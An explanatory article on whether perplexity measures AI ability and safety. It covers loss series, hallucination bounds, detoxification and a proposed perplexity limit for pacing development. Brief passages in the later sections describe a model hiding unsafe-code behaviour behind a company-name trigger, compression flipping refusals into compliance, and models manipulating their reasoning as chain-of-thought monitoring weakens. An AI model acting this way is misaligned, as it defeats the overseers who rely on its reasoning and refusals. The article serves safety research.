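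Tools have the same effect. A model that can run a short program will get the product right almost every time, and a model that can search the web doesn't have to remember every fact. The model must also be trained to use tools well, including when to run a program and what to do if the result looks wrong. The base model's probabilities for a fixed text are the same whether or not the finished system has these tools.

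### OpenAI's loss series

Until late 2026, outsiders could not compare loss with ability in the leading commercial models, because the companies kept their losses secret. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's losses going back to GPT-3.5. The table combines the approximate figures for the two oldest models with more exact ones from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The perplexities follow from the losses, which are in nats per token:

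| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o and o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 2.14 |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 2.08 |

The test text is a fixed set of held-out code from OpenAI's codebase (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026). In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, their analysis for METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, they fitted two straight lines to the loss over time. Up to February 2026, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year, which lowers perplexity by 2% a year. After that, it fell by about 0.156 a year, which lowers perplexity by 14% a year.

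Pachocki links a loss of about 0.76 to the start of groundbreaking results in mathematics, and he expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. But the mathematical results came from a model that also had reinforcement learning and long reasoning, so the loss of its base model was only one of the causes. A model with the same loss but the post-training methods of 2023 might have produced no such results. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The 0.76 figure therefore describes one successful model and only weakly supports a forecast of what models will do at 0.70.

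The steep fall in loss in 2026 may also be less of a break from the earlier trend than it looks. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up. The timing fits Spud, a base model from about March 2026 that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the loss was unusually flat before 2026 and won't necessarily keep falling at the new rate. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim to know that it is true.

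### Doubts about the series

OpenAI admits that its held-out set is small, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. In a small set, a few unusual files can noticeably change a model's average loss. The text also comes from a single company, so a model could get better at predicting that company's libraries and habits without improving as much on other text.

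The series may also not correct for a change of tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one called cl100k, and GPT-4o used one with a larger vocabulary, o200k. If the new tokeniser splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the loss per token rises by about 5% even though prediction has not changed. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then correspond to about 0.86 in GPT-4's tokens, and the uncorrected series would hide most of the progress between the two models. This could make the early part of the curve look too flat, but it can't explain the steep fall in 2026, long after the tokeniser changed.

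The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase describes this as unlikely but possible. Ord's more specific criticism, which Ivanov discusses in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, is that the test text is code. Developers have emphasised code more in training recent models, so loss on code may have fallen faster than the models improved in general. Lourie, Hu and Cho's comparison of C4 and RedPajama models makes this plausible.

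### Equal losses and unequal scores

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, whose 2020 work on scaling laws helped to make loss a planning tool, published a reply. He is now chief science officer at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. He gave Anthropic's own losses and compared them, and OpenAI's, with scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one number:

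| Model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The Claude losses come from 机器之心's report, and the OpenAI scores also appear in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026). The two companies used different texts, so Claude's much lower numbers don't mean that it predicts text better.

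From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss fell by only 0.002. Epoch AI estimates that the top score has recently risen by 16.6 points a year, so this gain equals about 16 months of progress, if a point means the same on both versions of the index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scored 12 points below o3. GPT-4o is a more natural comparison for GPT-4.5, since neither model reasons at length before answering. Of those two, GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and scored 10 points higher.

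The three Claude models came out between June 2024 and February 2025. Their scores rose by 10.5 points, close to the pace of the best models, while their loss stayed the same to three decimal places. One would expect equal losses if companies had repeatedly trained the same base model further, or made only slight changes to it.

Small differences on the index are unreliable. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-5.2 a score of 152, with an uncertainty range of 149 to 157. If Anthropic's version is about as precise, the 2.9-point gap between Claude 3.5 and 3.6 could be noise, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is too large to be. Anthropic also tested Claude models in their best internal set-up and OpenAI's models in the set-up available to the public. This could distort comparisons between the two companies' models, though it matters less when comparing models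 from the same company.

Kaplan picked these models to make his point, and they date from when companies first used reinforcement learning on a large scale to teach reasoning. A new method may bring unusually large gains at the start. The examples show that a large gain at equal loss is possible, but they are a poor guide to how large the gain usually is.

### A break in the loss but not in the scores

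The loss of OpenAI's models doesn't track the timing of gains in ability either. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that the loss changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in that time came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. Epoch AI found that the best index score began growing nearly twice as fast in April 2024, during this flat stretch. In 2026 the loss began to fall about seven times as fast, but the index showed no matching acceleration.

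Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarises a possible explanation for the gap between perplexity and capability measures in OpenAI's models, which METR researchers Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich put forward on 5 December. They suggest that models differ both in how well the base model predicts text and in how effectively the finished model uses many output tokens. The capability indices let models write as much as they need, so an improvement in either can raise the score. The balance between the two has varied over time across OpenAI's models.

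If gains in 2024 and 2025 came mostly from better use of output tokens, and gains in 2026 came more from better prediction, the score could rise steadily while the loss stayed flat and then dropped. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that went through less review than its research reports. The size of the break is also uncertain. Depending on how METR fits the trend, the loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since early 2026 as before.

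Anthropic's history is another test of whether reinforcement learning caused the earlier acceleration. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist looked at each company's best scores separately and found that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that both were the same one-time effect of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which reached Anthropic later. Others attribute the second acceleration to AI agents that help with AI development. Better pretraining may also have contributed to Anthropic's acceleration, since its loss fell from 0.279 in February 2025 to 0.250 by April 2026. OpenAI's acceleration is clearer evidence for the effect of reinforcement learning because its loss barely changed during that period.

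### Nineteen open models

A fairer estimate needs more models, chosen without regard to the result. Vladimir Ivanov, working at the research group Aether, made such an estimate on 30 November. He used every open-weight reasoning model (one whose parameters anyone can download) for which he could find the base model and a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. He left out DeepSeek V4 Pro because it was too large for his machine. The remaining 19 models came out between January 2025 and July 2026 and range from 8 billion to a trillion parameters.

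Ivanov measured each base model's loss on new text and corrected it for differences between tokenisers. He then fitted a formula of the form

index score = a + b × loss + c × release date

The loss is the base model's, while the date and score are the finished model's. The coefficient c estimates how much higher a model would score than one released a year earlier with the same base-model loss. The estimate was 6.9 points a year (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The formula accounted for 90% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.90).

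For comparison, Ivanov applied Epoch AI's method for measuring the frontier to open-weight models since reasoning models arrived. The best score rose by 13.3 points a year. Scores at a fixed perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% as fast, with an interval from 35% to 75%.

The release date stands for everything that improved over time without lowering the loss, including longer reasoning and better example answers, so the estimate doesn't show that reinforcement learning supplied half of the progress. The release date may also reflect better pretraining text, which Mayilvahanan and colleagues found can help with tasks even at equal loss. However, the estimate leaves out the initial jump from ordinary models to reasoning models, such as the 15.5 points between GPT-4o and o1, because every model in the sample already reasons before it answers.

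The high R² also needs to be interpreted with care. It reflects loss and date together, and a high value is easier to reach when models differ in size as much as these do. Newer models also tend to have lower losses, so the two influences are hard to separate with only 19 models. Ivanov found that simple changes to the method hardly affected the result. More drastic ones, such as using models from only one laboratory, changed it more, but 52% always stayed within the margin of error.

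Ivanov also used the data to test Ord's objection about code. He calculated losses on three mixtures of three datasets (web pages, code, and miscellaneous text), all newer than the models' training data. Losses on the three mixtures were strongly correlated, and the choice of mixture hardly changed the estimate. This is good evidence that code is a usable test text for comparing open models. It is weaker evidence for OpenAI's series, which relies on one company's code, because losses on the individual datasets did not always agree as closely as losses on the mixtures.

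Ivanov doesn't know whether the 52% also applies to the leading closed models. Their developers may spend a different share of their effort on post-training, and they could change that share if pretraining became harder or were limited. If developers could improve only post-training, scores might rise at a different rate than they did when developers were free to improve everything.

### How far pretraining limits later gains

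Pachocki accepts that developers use many methods besides pretraining, but he thinks these mostly make use of the intelligence that pretraining supplies. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, divides the work similarly. Pretraining gives a model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the surrounding software, or harness, lets it apply the knowledge to a task. If that is right, a measure of pretraining would still indicate how capable a model could eventually become, even if it didn't capture the model's current ability. Raschka's account is an informed opinion, and he gives no measurements of the later stages.

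There is a good theoretical reason to expect ability after reinforcement learning to depend somewhat on the base model's perplexity. Reinforcement learning depends on the base model's coverage, and small differences in prediction multiply over a long solution. Suppose a solution has 20 steps. A base model that gets each step right 90% of the time writes the whole solution correctly in 12% of attempts, so 16 attempts will usually include a correct one. At 80% per step, the rate is 1.2%, and 16 attempts include a correct one only 17% of the time. At 60%, the rate is about 1 in 27,000, and training would almost never have a correct solution to reward.

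But this limit can move during training. A model that practises on shorter problems may get better at the individual steps, and then begin to solve longer problems that it could not solve before. The base model therefore determines what reinforcement learning can start with, but does not necessarily set a final limit. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 also shows how little we can infer from the loss about how much a model can still improve. If a base model with a loss of about 0.90 has a ceiling, GPT-4o was at least 22 points below it, and nobody could have inferred that gap from the loss.

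Anthropic's models from 2026 give the best support for the view that pretraining still matters after heavy reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports both loss and index score for seven of them:

| Claude model | Loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Unreleased model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
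| Unreleased model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Unreleased model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The correlation between loss and score is −0.95, and in 20 of the 21 pairs of models, the one with lower loss scored higher. The exception is Opus 5.5, which scored slightly higher than the August model despite having a higher loss. These models are close in date, so their later training was probably more alike than that of GPT-4o and o3. Even so, the August model and Fable 5.2 have almost the same loss but scored 3.6 points apart.

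The correlation can't show how much of the gain came from pretraining, because Anthropic was also improving its reinforcement learning during those months. The November model had both the best base and the most recent post-training. Ivanov's formula is meant to separate these influences, but it does so only statistically, for models that different laboratories trained in different ways.

A direct test would apply the same reinforcement learning to base models with different losses and measure whether the differences in ability grow, shrink or stay the same. The learning-rate experiments of Yano and colleagues came close, but their models learned from example answers, and the losses differed because of a training setting rather than model size or the amount of training text. Those results are therefore weak evidence about the much larger difference in loss between GPT-4o and GPT-6.2 Astra.

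## Does lower perplexity make a model's behaviour safer?

Lower perplexity doesn't by itself make a model safer. A model that predicts human writing better also predicts people's misconceptions and insults better, and it will still make up answers about facts it had no chance to learn. Developers can reduce these problems by changing the training text or adding post-training, though this sometimes raises perplexity. Other dangerous behaviour is so rare that it could become much more common with hardly any change in perplexity. Better prediction can still help with safety, because a model that has learned more about text is often easier to correct.

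### Popular misconceptions

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting people's wrong answers as well as their right ones. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) therefore predicts that larger models will make fewer mistakes in multiplication, which come from learning the training text badly, but will repeat popular misconceptions more often, because they have learned that text well.

"TruthfulQA: Measuring How Models Mimic Human Falsehoods" tests language models on 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories. The best model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The largest models in each family were generally the least truthful. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3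 model answered only that you smash a mirror, which is true but useless, while the largest answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

The scoring and the choice of questions explain part of this pattern. An irrelevant answer or "no comment" counted as truthful, which helped small models because they often gave such answers. Lin and colleagues also selected 437 of the questions by discarding those that the largest GPT-3 model consistently got right, which lowered that model's score. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where evasive answers were impossible, and they did better than small models on similarly worded questions that involved no misconception. Both results support the explanation that the models were imitating human errors.

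Lin and colleagues compared models by size, not perplexity, and most of their models had no post-training. According to Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, post-training has since reduced common misconceptions and conspiracy theories in models' answers. The TruthfulQA results are therefore better evidence about what pretraining teaches than about today's assistants.

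### Tasks on which larger models do worse

TruthfulQA was an early case of inverse scaling, in which larger models do worse on a task. In *Inverse Scaling*, McKenzie and colleagues (2023) ran a public contest to find more cases and collected 11 datasets. On some of these, models repeated a memorised phrase when the instructions asked for something else, and on others they solved an easier problem than the one in the question.

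The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* describes one of the tasks, in which a model judges whether a bet was worth taking. The prompt contains several solved examples in which every good bet happened to win and every bad bet happened to lose. The final question breaks this pattern. For example, someone takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $50, and wins. The bet loses $85 on average, so taking it was a mistake. But a model that has learned from the examples that winning bets are good bets will approve of it. Judging bets by their average return and judging them by their outcome both fit the examples perfectly, so being better at finding patterns doesn't help a model choose the right rule.

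Many of these trends did not last. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that on six of the 11 tasks, scores rose again once the models were large enough. With one worked example in the prompt, none of the tasks still showed a steady decline. McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge such reversals, and some trends went the other way, from improvement to decline. A trend among small models is therefore a poor guide to how larger models will behave.

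Inverse scaling still occurs on particular problems. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) identifies 115 benchmark problems on which larger models did worse, between 3.9% and 11.3% of the problems in each benchmark. On these, Llama models with up to 13 billion parameters scored 48% to 68%, and those with 70 billion or more scored 41% to 54%. The gap is partly due to how the problems were selected, since some problems in any large collection will favour small models by chance. Limiting the length of the answers reversed the order, so the larger models may have known the answers but made errors in long explanations. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) similarly presents tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer.

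### Why a good predictor invents facts

A model learns misconceptions from its training text. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, argued that a base model can be expected to state plausible falsehoods, usually called hallucinations, even if everything in its training text is true.

Suppose a document is about to give the birthday of someone who isn't in the model's training data. The model minimizes its expected loss, at 8.5 bits, by giving each of the 365 dates the same probability. If it put 99% of its probability on "I don't know" and spread the rest evenly over the dates, its loss on the real date would be 15.2 bits. People who write down a birthday nearly always know it, so pretraining moves the probability to the dates. When the model generates the sentence, it then picks a date at random and is wrong 364 times out of 365.

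The argument covers arbitrary facts, which a model can learn only by reading them. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example that *The Shining* came out in 1977, a date no rule could predict. Arithmetic is different, because a model can learn the rules and apply them to new numbers.

Kalai and Vempala used a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will have to guess. The share of facts in new text that the training text doesn't contain is about equal to the share of training facts that appear only once. This is because a statement removed at random from the training text will be missing from the rest only if it appeared once. So if 20% of the birthday statements in the training text appear once, about 20% of the birthdays in new text will be unfamiliar.

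A calibrated model assigns unfamiliar statements about the same total probability as they have in real text, which is 20% in this example. The model can't separate the true ones from the false ones, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to false statements. As a result, about 20% of the birthdays it writes are hallucinated.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues extended the argument to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

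error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the number of facts that appear once divided by N, the number of training examples, m is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With 100 million examples of birthdays, s = 20% and m = 364, the error rate is at least 18% minus δ. Kalai and Vempala's original bound had a much larger term for the number of possible falsehoods, so for birthdays it would have guaranteed no minimum error rate.

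### Why low loss goes with calibration

The last term, δ, connects the argument to perplexity. Take all the answers to which a model gives more than a certain probability. Suppose that they make up a share a of the real text and that the model gives them a total probability of b. If we multiply each of their probabilities by s and rescale everything to sum to one, the loss becomes

new loss = old loss − a × log s + log(1 + (s − 1) × b)

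The slope of this function at s = 1 is b − a. If b is larger than a, a slightly smaller s lowers the loss, and if b is smaller, a slightly larger s does. So a and b must be equal at the lowest loss, which makes δ, the difference between them, zero. A model could avoid inventing birthdays by giving all its probability to those it has read, but it would then predict new text worse.

Real models mostly behave as this predicts. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tested models from several families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, on written answers, and counted different wordings of the same answer as one. Base models that answered directly were reliably well calibrated, but post-trained models and base models that first reasoned step by step were not.

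Not every reduction in perplexity makes a model invent more. If the training text contains no errors, a model with exactly the right probabilities would make no errors, although learning those probabilities would take an impossible amount of text. The bound depends on how many facts appear only once, and a model's loss can fall for many reasons that don't change this number, such as better grammar or reasoning.

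### Objections to the argument

The proofs assume that the training examples are independent and contain no errors. Kalai and Vempala expect errors in the text would only make hallucination more common. Their original proof also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is less realistic. For example, if the training text mentions someone's summer birthday party, their birthday is unlikely to fall in another season.

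The bound also does not explain why models invent books and articles, which are among the best-known hallucinations. Real books and articles usually appear many times in the training text, on web pages and in reference lists, so there is no statistical reason for a model to make up false ones. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a 2026 paper in *Nature*, suggests that neural networks are less reliable than databases at storing titles.

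In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) trained small models on facts about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then repeated as few as 5% of the training examples to make the models overconfident about them. This reduced hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight set-ups. The experiment supports the idea that developers can reduce hallucination by accepting worse calibration, but it tested only simple facts in a controlled setting.

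However, calibration may not be the real cause of hallucination. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, looked at the total probability that a model gives to statements outside its training data. Under the same assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, they proved that any model that produces new statements will very probably hallucinate, whether or not it is calibrated. Worse calibration therefore reduces hallucination only if the model also makes fewer new statements. In their proof, as in Kalai and Vempala's, a statement counts as true only if the source of the training text could have produced it, so neither proof is very informative about a model that correctly works out something new.

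*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that enough good data and a suitable training method can make hallucinations as rare as one likes. This is compatible with the bound, since more data could turn one-off facts into repeated ones. But the paper doesn't show that anyone could collect that much data. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear only once stays about the same as the collection grows.

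### Teaching a model to decline

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues stress that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. A program that looks up answers in a database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates, though it would have a very high perplexity. Post-training can move a model toward this behaviour. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a Llama model and a Gemma model of similar size both gave correct descriptions for 38.8% of the questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%, because Llama declined to answer far more often.

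Most benchmarks give no credit for declining to answer, so guessing scores better. A model that has a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining. If benchmarks deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would lose 0.4 points on average.

The *Nature* paper tested a simple remedy on four leading models from 2025. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they didn't, it declined. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, many of them obscure:

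| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with the check | Wrong with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed between a third and two thirds of the wrong answers, but it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer trying to top an accuracy ranking would leave it out. When the instructions stated how much credit a model would get for declining to answer, the check improved every model's score. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) adds that declining doesn't give a model the knowledge it lacks. An agent that doesn't know a web page has a "Submit" button may admit it is stuck, but it still can't send the form.

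### Removing harmful text

Predicting human writing well also means predicting insults and threats. The obvious remedy is to remove them from the training text. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, measured what this does to both the loss and the output. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on C4 web pages after removing every page that an automatic classifier scored above a certain level of toxicity. The last column gives the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a harmless prompt was toxic, according to the same classifier:

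| Highest score kept | Pages kept | Loss on the least toxic pages | Loss on the most toxic pages | Chance of toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 2.30 | 2.62 | 44% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 2.33 | 3.16 | 28% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 2.32 | 3.28 | 20% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 2.47 | 3.52 | 17% |

As the filter became stricter, the output became less toxic and the loss on toxic pages rose a lot. That rise is part of the aim, since a model that rarely writes insults must give them a low probability. The two milder filters hardly changed the loss on harmless pages, but the strictest one made the model predict C4 as a whole about as badly as an unfiltered model with less than a third as many parameters.

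Average loss also hides how unevenly filtering affects different groups' language. The filtered models' loss rose more on tweets in African-American English than on tweets in white-aligned English, which the unfiltered model already predicted better. Only about 0.07% of the documents in C4 are in African-American English, so a rise of one nat per token on those documents would raise the average by only about 0.0007 nats.

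Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, found the same problem with methods that modify an already trained GPT-2 model. One method raised perplexity on harmless tweets by a factor of 2.1 when they were in white-aligned English, but by a factor of 4.3 when they mentioned minority identities. Another method, at its strongest setting, raised the ratio of perplexity on African-American English to perplexity on white-aligned English from about 3 to almost 400. Human raters judged the output of every method less toxic than the original model's, but they also found that it strayed from the topic more after prompts in African-American English.

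The likely cause is the classifiers' training data. Annotators often mislabel African-American English as toxic, and many insults mention minorities, so a classifier learns to associate the dialect and words such as "gay" with toxicity. Welbl and colleagues found that, after strong filtering, people judged most of the outputs with high toxicity scores to be harmless. A low toxicity score can therefore be as misleading as a low perplexity. Measuring perplexity helped find the harm in this case only because the researchers measured it separately for each group.

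### Learning from harmful text without imitating it

A developer doesn't have to choose between imitating harmful text and removing it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, compared ordinary pretraining with five alternatives, using models of 124 million parameters. The most successful was conditional training. A program scores every sentence in the training text and puts one of two markers in front of it, "good" or "bad". The model still learns to predict everything, but it learns the two kinds of sentence separately:

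P(text) = P(good) × P(text | good) + P(bad) × P(text | bad)

When people use the model, the software starts each answer with the "good" marker, so the model draws only on training text that has that marker. If 2% of the sentences in the training text are offensive, a perfect predictor trained without markers would write an offensive sentence 2% of the time. Training with markers would reduce that to almost zero, though the model would have learned just as much about offensive language.

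In the experiment, the average toxicity score of the output fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. To measure any loss of capability, Korbak and colleagues calculated the Kullback-Leibler divergence between GPT-3's predictions and each model's on text that GPT-3 had written. This divergence ranks the models in the same order as their perplexity on that text. Among the methods that used feedback, conditional training had both the lowest toxicity and the lowest divergence. Filtering also worked well, but on two of the three tasks it increased the divergence more than any other method.

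Conditional training matched ordinary pretraining on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, but did worse at writing programs. Models trained with markers from the beginning did better on a test of whether they give away personal details, scoring 0.0013 compared with 0.0018 for models trained with markers only in the second half. None of the methods made models safe against someone determined to provoke bad output, and all the methods' scores were still getting worse after ten rounds of increasingly effective prompts.

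Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether training on text about misbehaving AI systems makes a model misbehave. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on different amounts of text about AI conduct. More documents about misbehaving AI made the models misbehave more, while more documents about well-behaved AI lowered their misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training weakened these effects but did not remove them. Ordinary web pages seldom discuss how an AI system should behave, so perplexity on such pages would be a poor way to tell these models apart.

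Developers can also filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues that this gives open-weight models safeguards that are hard to undo by further training. The filter works if the model's loss is high on the dangerous subject and unchanged on everything else, which an average over all subjects would not show.

### Misbehaviour too rare to show

Suppose that a test text contains one place in every 100,000 tokens where an assistant should refuse a dangerous request. One model gives the first word of the refusal a probability of 0.5, and another gives it 0.01. The second model would go from refusing half of such requests to refusing one in a hundred. Its loss on that token is 3.9 nats higher, but its average loss is higher by only

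3.9 / 100,000 ≈ 0.00004

The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in OpenAI's loss series is about 0.08, which is about 2,000 times as large. OpenAI's published figures have at most three decimal places, so the change would not appear in them. If the second model also predicted the other tokens better by an average of 0.001 nats, it would have the lower perplexity.

More precise measurement would take a lot of text. If the difference between the two models' losses varies from token to token with a standard deviation of 0.1 nats, reducing the standard error to 0.00002 nats takes about 25 million independent tokens. Even then, the result would show only that the average loss had changed, not which behaviour caused it.

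The text used to measure perplexity often doesn't include the situations in which a model would be dangerous. A collection of program files has few conversations in which someone asks for help with a weapon. A model that writes unsafe code only when a prompt names a certain company would have normal perplexity on files that never mention that company. A perplexity test also gives the model real text as context at every step, so the test never covers situations that arise from the model's own earlier actions.

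Testing on the right subject doesn't fully solve the problem either. Welbl and colleagues proved this for a filter that rejects some of a model's outputs and makes it try again. If the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the new probability of a text x is

P_new(x) = P(x) × (chance of accepting x) / (average chance of acceptance) ≥ ε × P(x)

The inequality holds because the average chance of acceptance is at most 1. For a text of n tokens, the loss per token can therefore rise by no more than −(1/n) × ln ε. If a badly biased filter accepted only 1% of texts about actresses but all other texts, texts about actresses would almost disappear from the output. Yet on a 1,000-token article about an actress, the loss would rise by at most 0.0046 nats per token. The rise is so small because perplexity averages the effect of a single decision, whether to write about the subject,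 over every token in the article.

### Safety after compression

Compressing a model can also change its behaviour without anyone noticing. Dutta and colleagues found that many answers flip between right and wrong while accuracy stays the same, and refusals could flip too. Suppose a model always writes its most probable token, and its response to a harmful request has a 0.52 probability of starting with the first word of a refusal and a 0.48 probability of starting with the first word of a harmful answer. If compression swaps these probabilities, the model goes from always refusing the request to always complying. The loss on the refusal's first word rises by only 0.08 nats, even before it is averaged with the loss on other tokens.

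*Beyond Perplexity: Multi-dimensional Safety Evaluation of LLM Compression* (2024) tested compressed models for several kinds of harm. Compression sometimes made models produce less toxic text but treat social groups less fairly. Stronger compression affected some groups and dialects more than others. A developer who checked only toxicity could conclude that compression had made the model safer. The paper recommends reporting separate safety results for each group and dialect alongside perplexity.

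### How better prediction can help

A low loss can still be a useful warning, because loss on text that resembles a task is a good guide to performance on that task. If a new model is much better at predicting laboratory protocols or code that attacks computer systems, its developers have good reason to test it for dangerous abilities before release. They can't tell from the loss whether the model would misuse those abilities or refuse to help someone else misuse them.

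Good prediction also makes it easier to detect when a model is guessing. If a calibrated model doesn't know a birthday and answers twice, the two dates will agree once in 365 attempts. If it gives the right date a probability of 0.95, the dates will agree about 90% of the time. This is why the consistency check in the *Nature* paper can work, although it works less well on a model that post-training has made overconfident.

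Knowledge of harmful text also helps a model recognise it. Welbl and colleagues trained a toxicity detector on the internal features of their models. The most strictly filtered model wrote fewer insults than the unfiltered one, but the detector worked slightly less well with that model's features. The detector's F1 score, which combines how many toxic texts it finds with how often the texts it flags are toxic, was 0.73 with the filtered model and 0.78 with the unfiltered one.

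More capable models can also be easier to instruct. On the inverse scaling tasks, one worked example was enough to stop performance from falling as models grew. The evidence from TruthfulQA is weaker. Different prompts changed how often the largest GPT-3 model was truthful, but not how often it was both truthful and informative, so the prompts that raised truthfulness mostly made the model more evasive. Lin and colleagues also tried a prompt that encouraged false answers, and a model that follows instructions well will also follow instructions to answer falsely.

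## Could a limit on perplexity pace AI development?

A limit on perplexity could slow the leading laboratories, but they could still make models more capable through later training. They might also be able to raise a model's measured perplexity without weakening the model. Pachocki proposed such a limit on 22 November 2026, and Greg Brockman and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea eight days later. On 4 December, Kaplan replied that developers should combine several measures. Both companies say they want to pace AI development, which means slowing it when necessary so that safety work can keep up, but they disagree about what to measure.

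### The proposal

Pachocki asked developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not train models beyond the first limit until they had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, and would then set the next limit. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. In the same passage, quoted in Davidmanheim's *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (2026), he also asked developers to agree on how to test such models, and how to challenge the case for their safety, by the time anyone first uses them.

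He chooses perplexity mainly because he thinks surprising new abilities come mostly from better compression, which is the same as better prediction. He doesn't know what the next abilities will be, and he warns that possibly nobody is testing for them today. Tests cover only the abilities their designers thought of, whereas the loss falls no matter which ability comes next. Perplexity also works the same way no matter how much of the research AI systems do themselves.

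Another reason comes from Pachocki's September essay, *An Alien Mind* (2026), in which he wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring, OpenAI's main method for checking whether its models are aligned, was becoming less reliable. OpenAI tries to leave a model's reasoning unsupervised so that the model has no incentive to hide its thoughts. This is getting harder because models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Finally, better pretraining makes them much more capable without any written reasoning.

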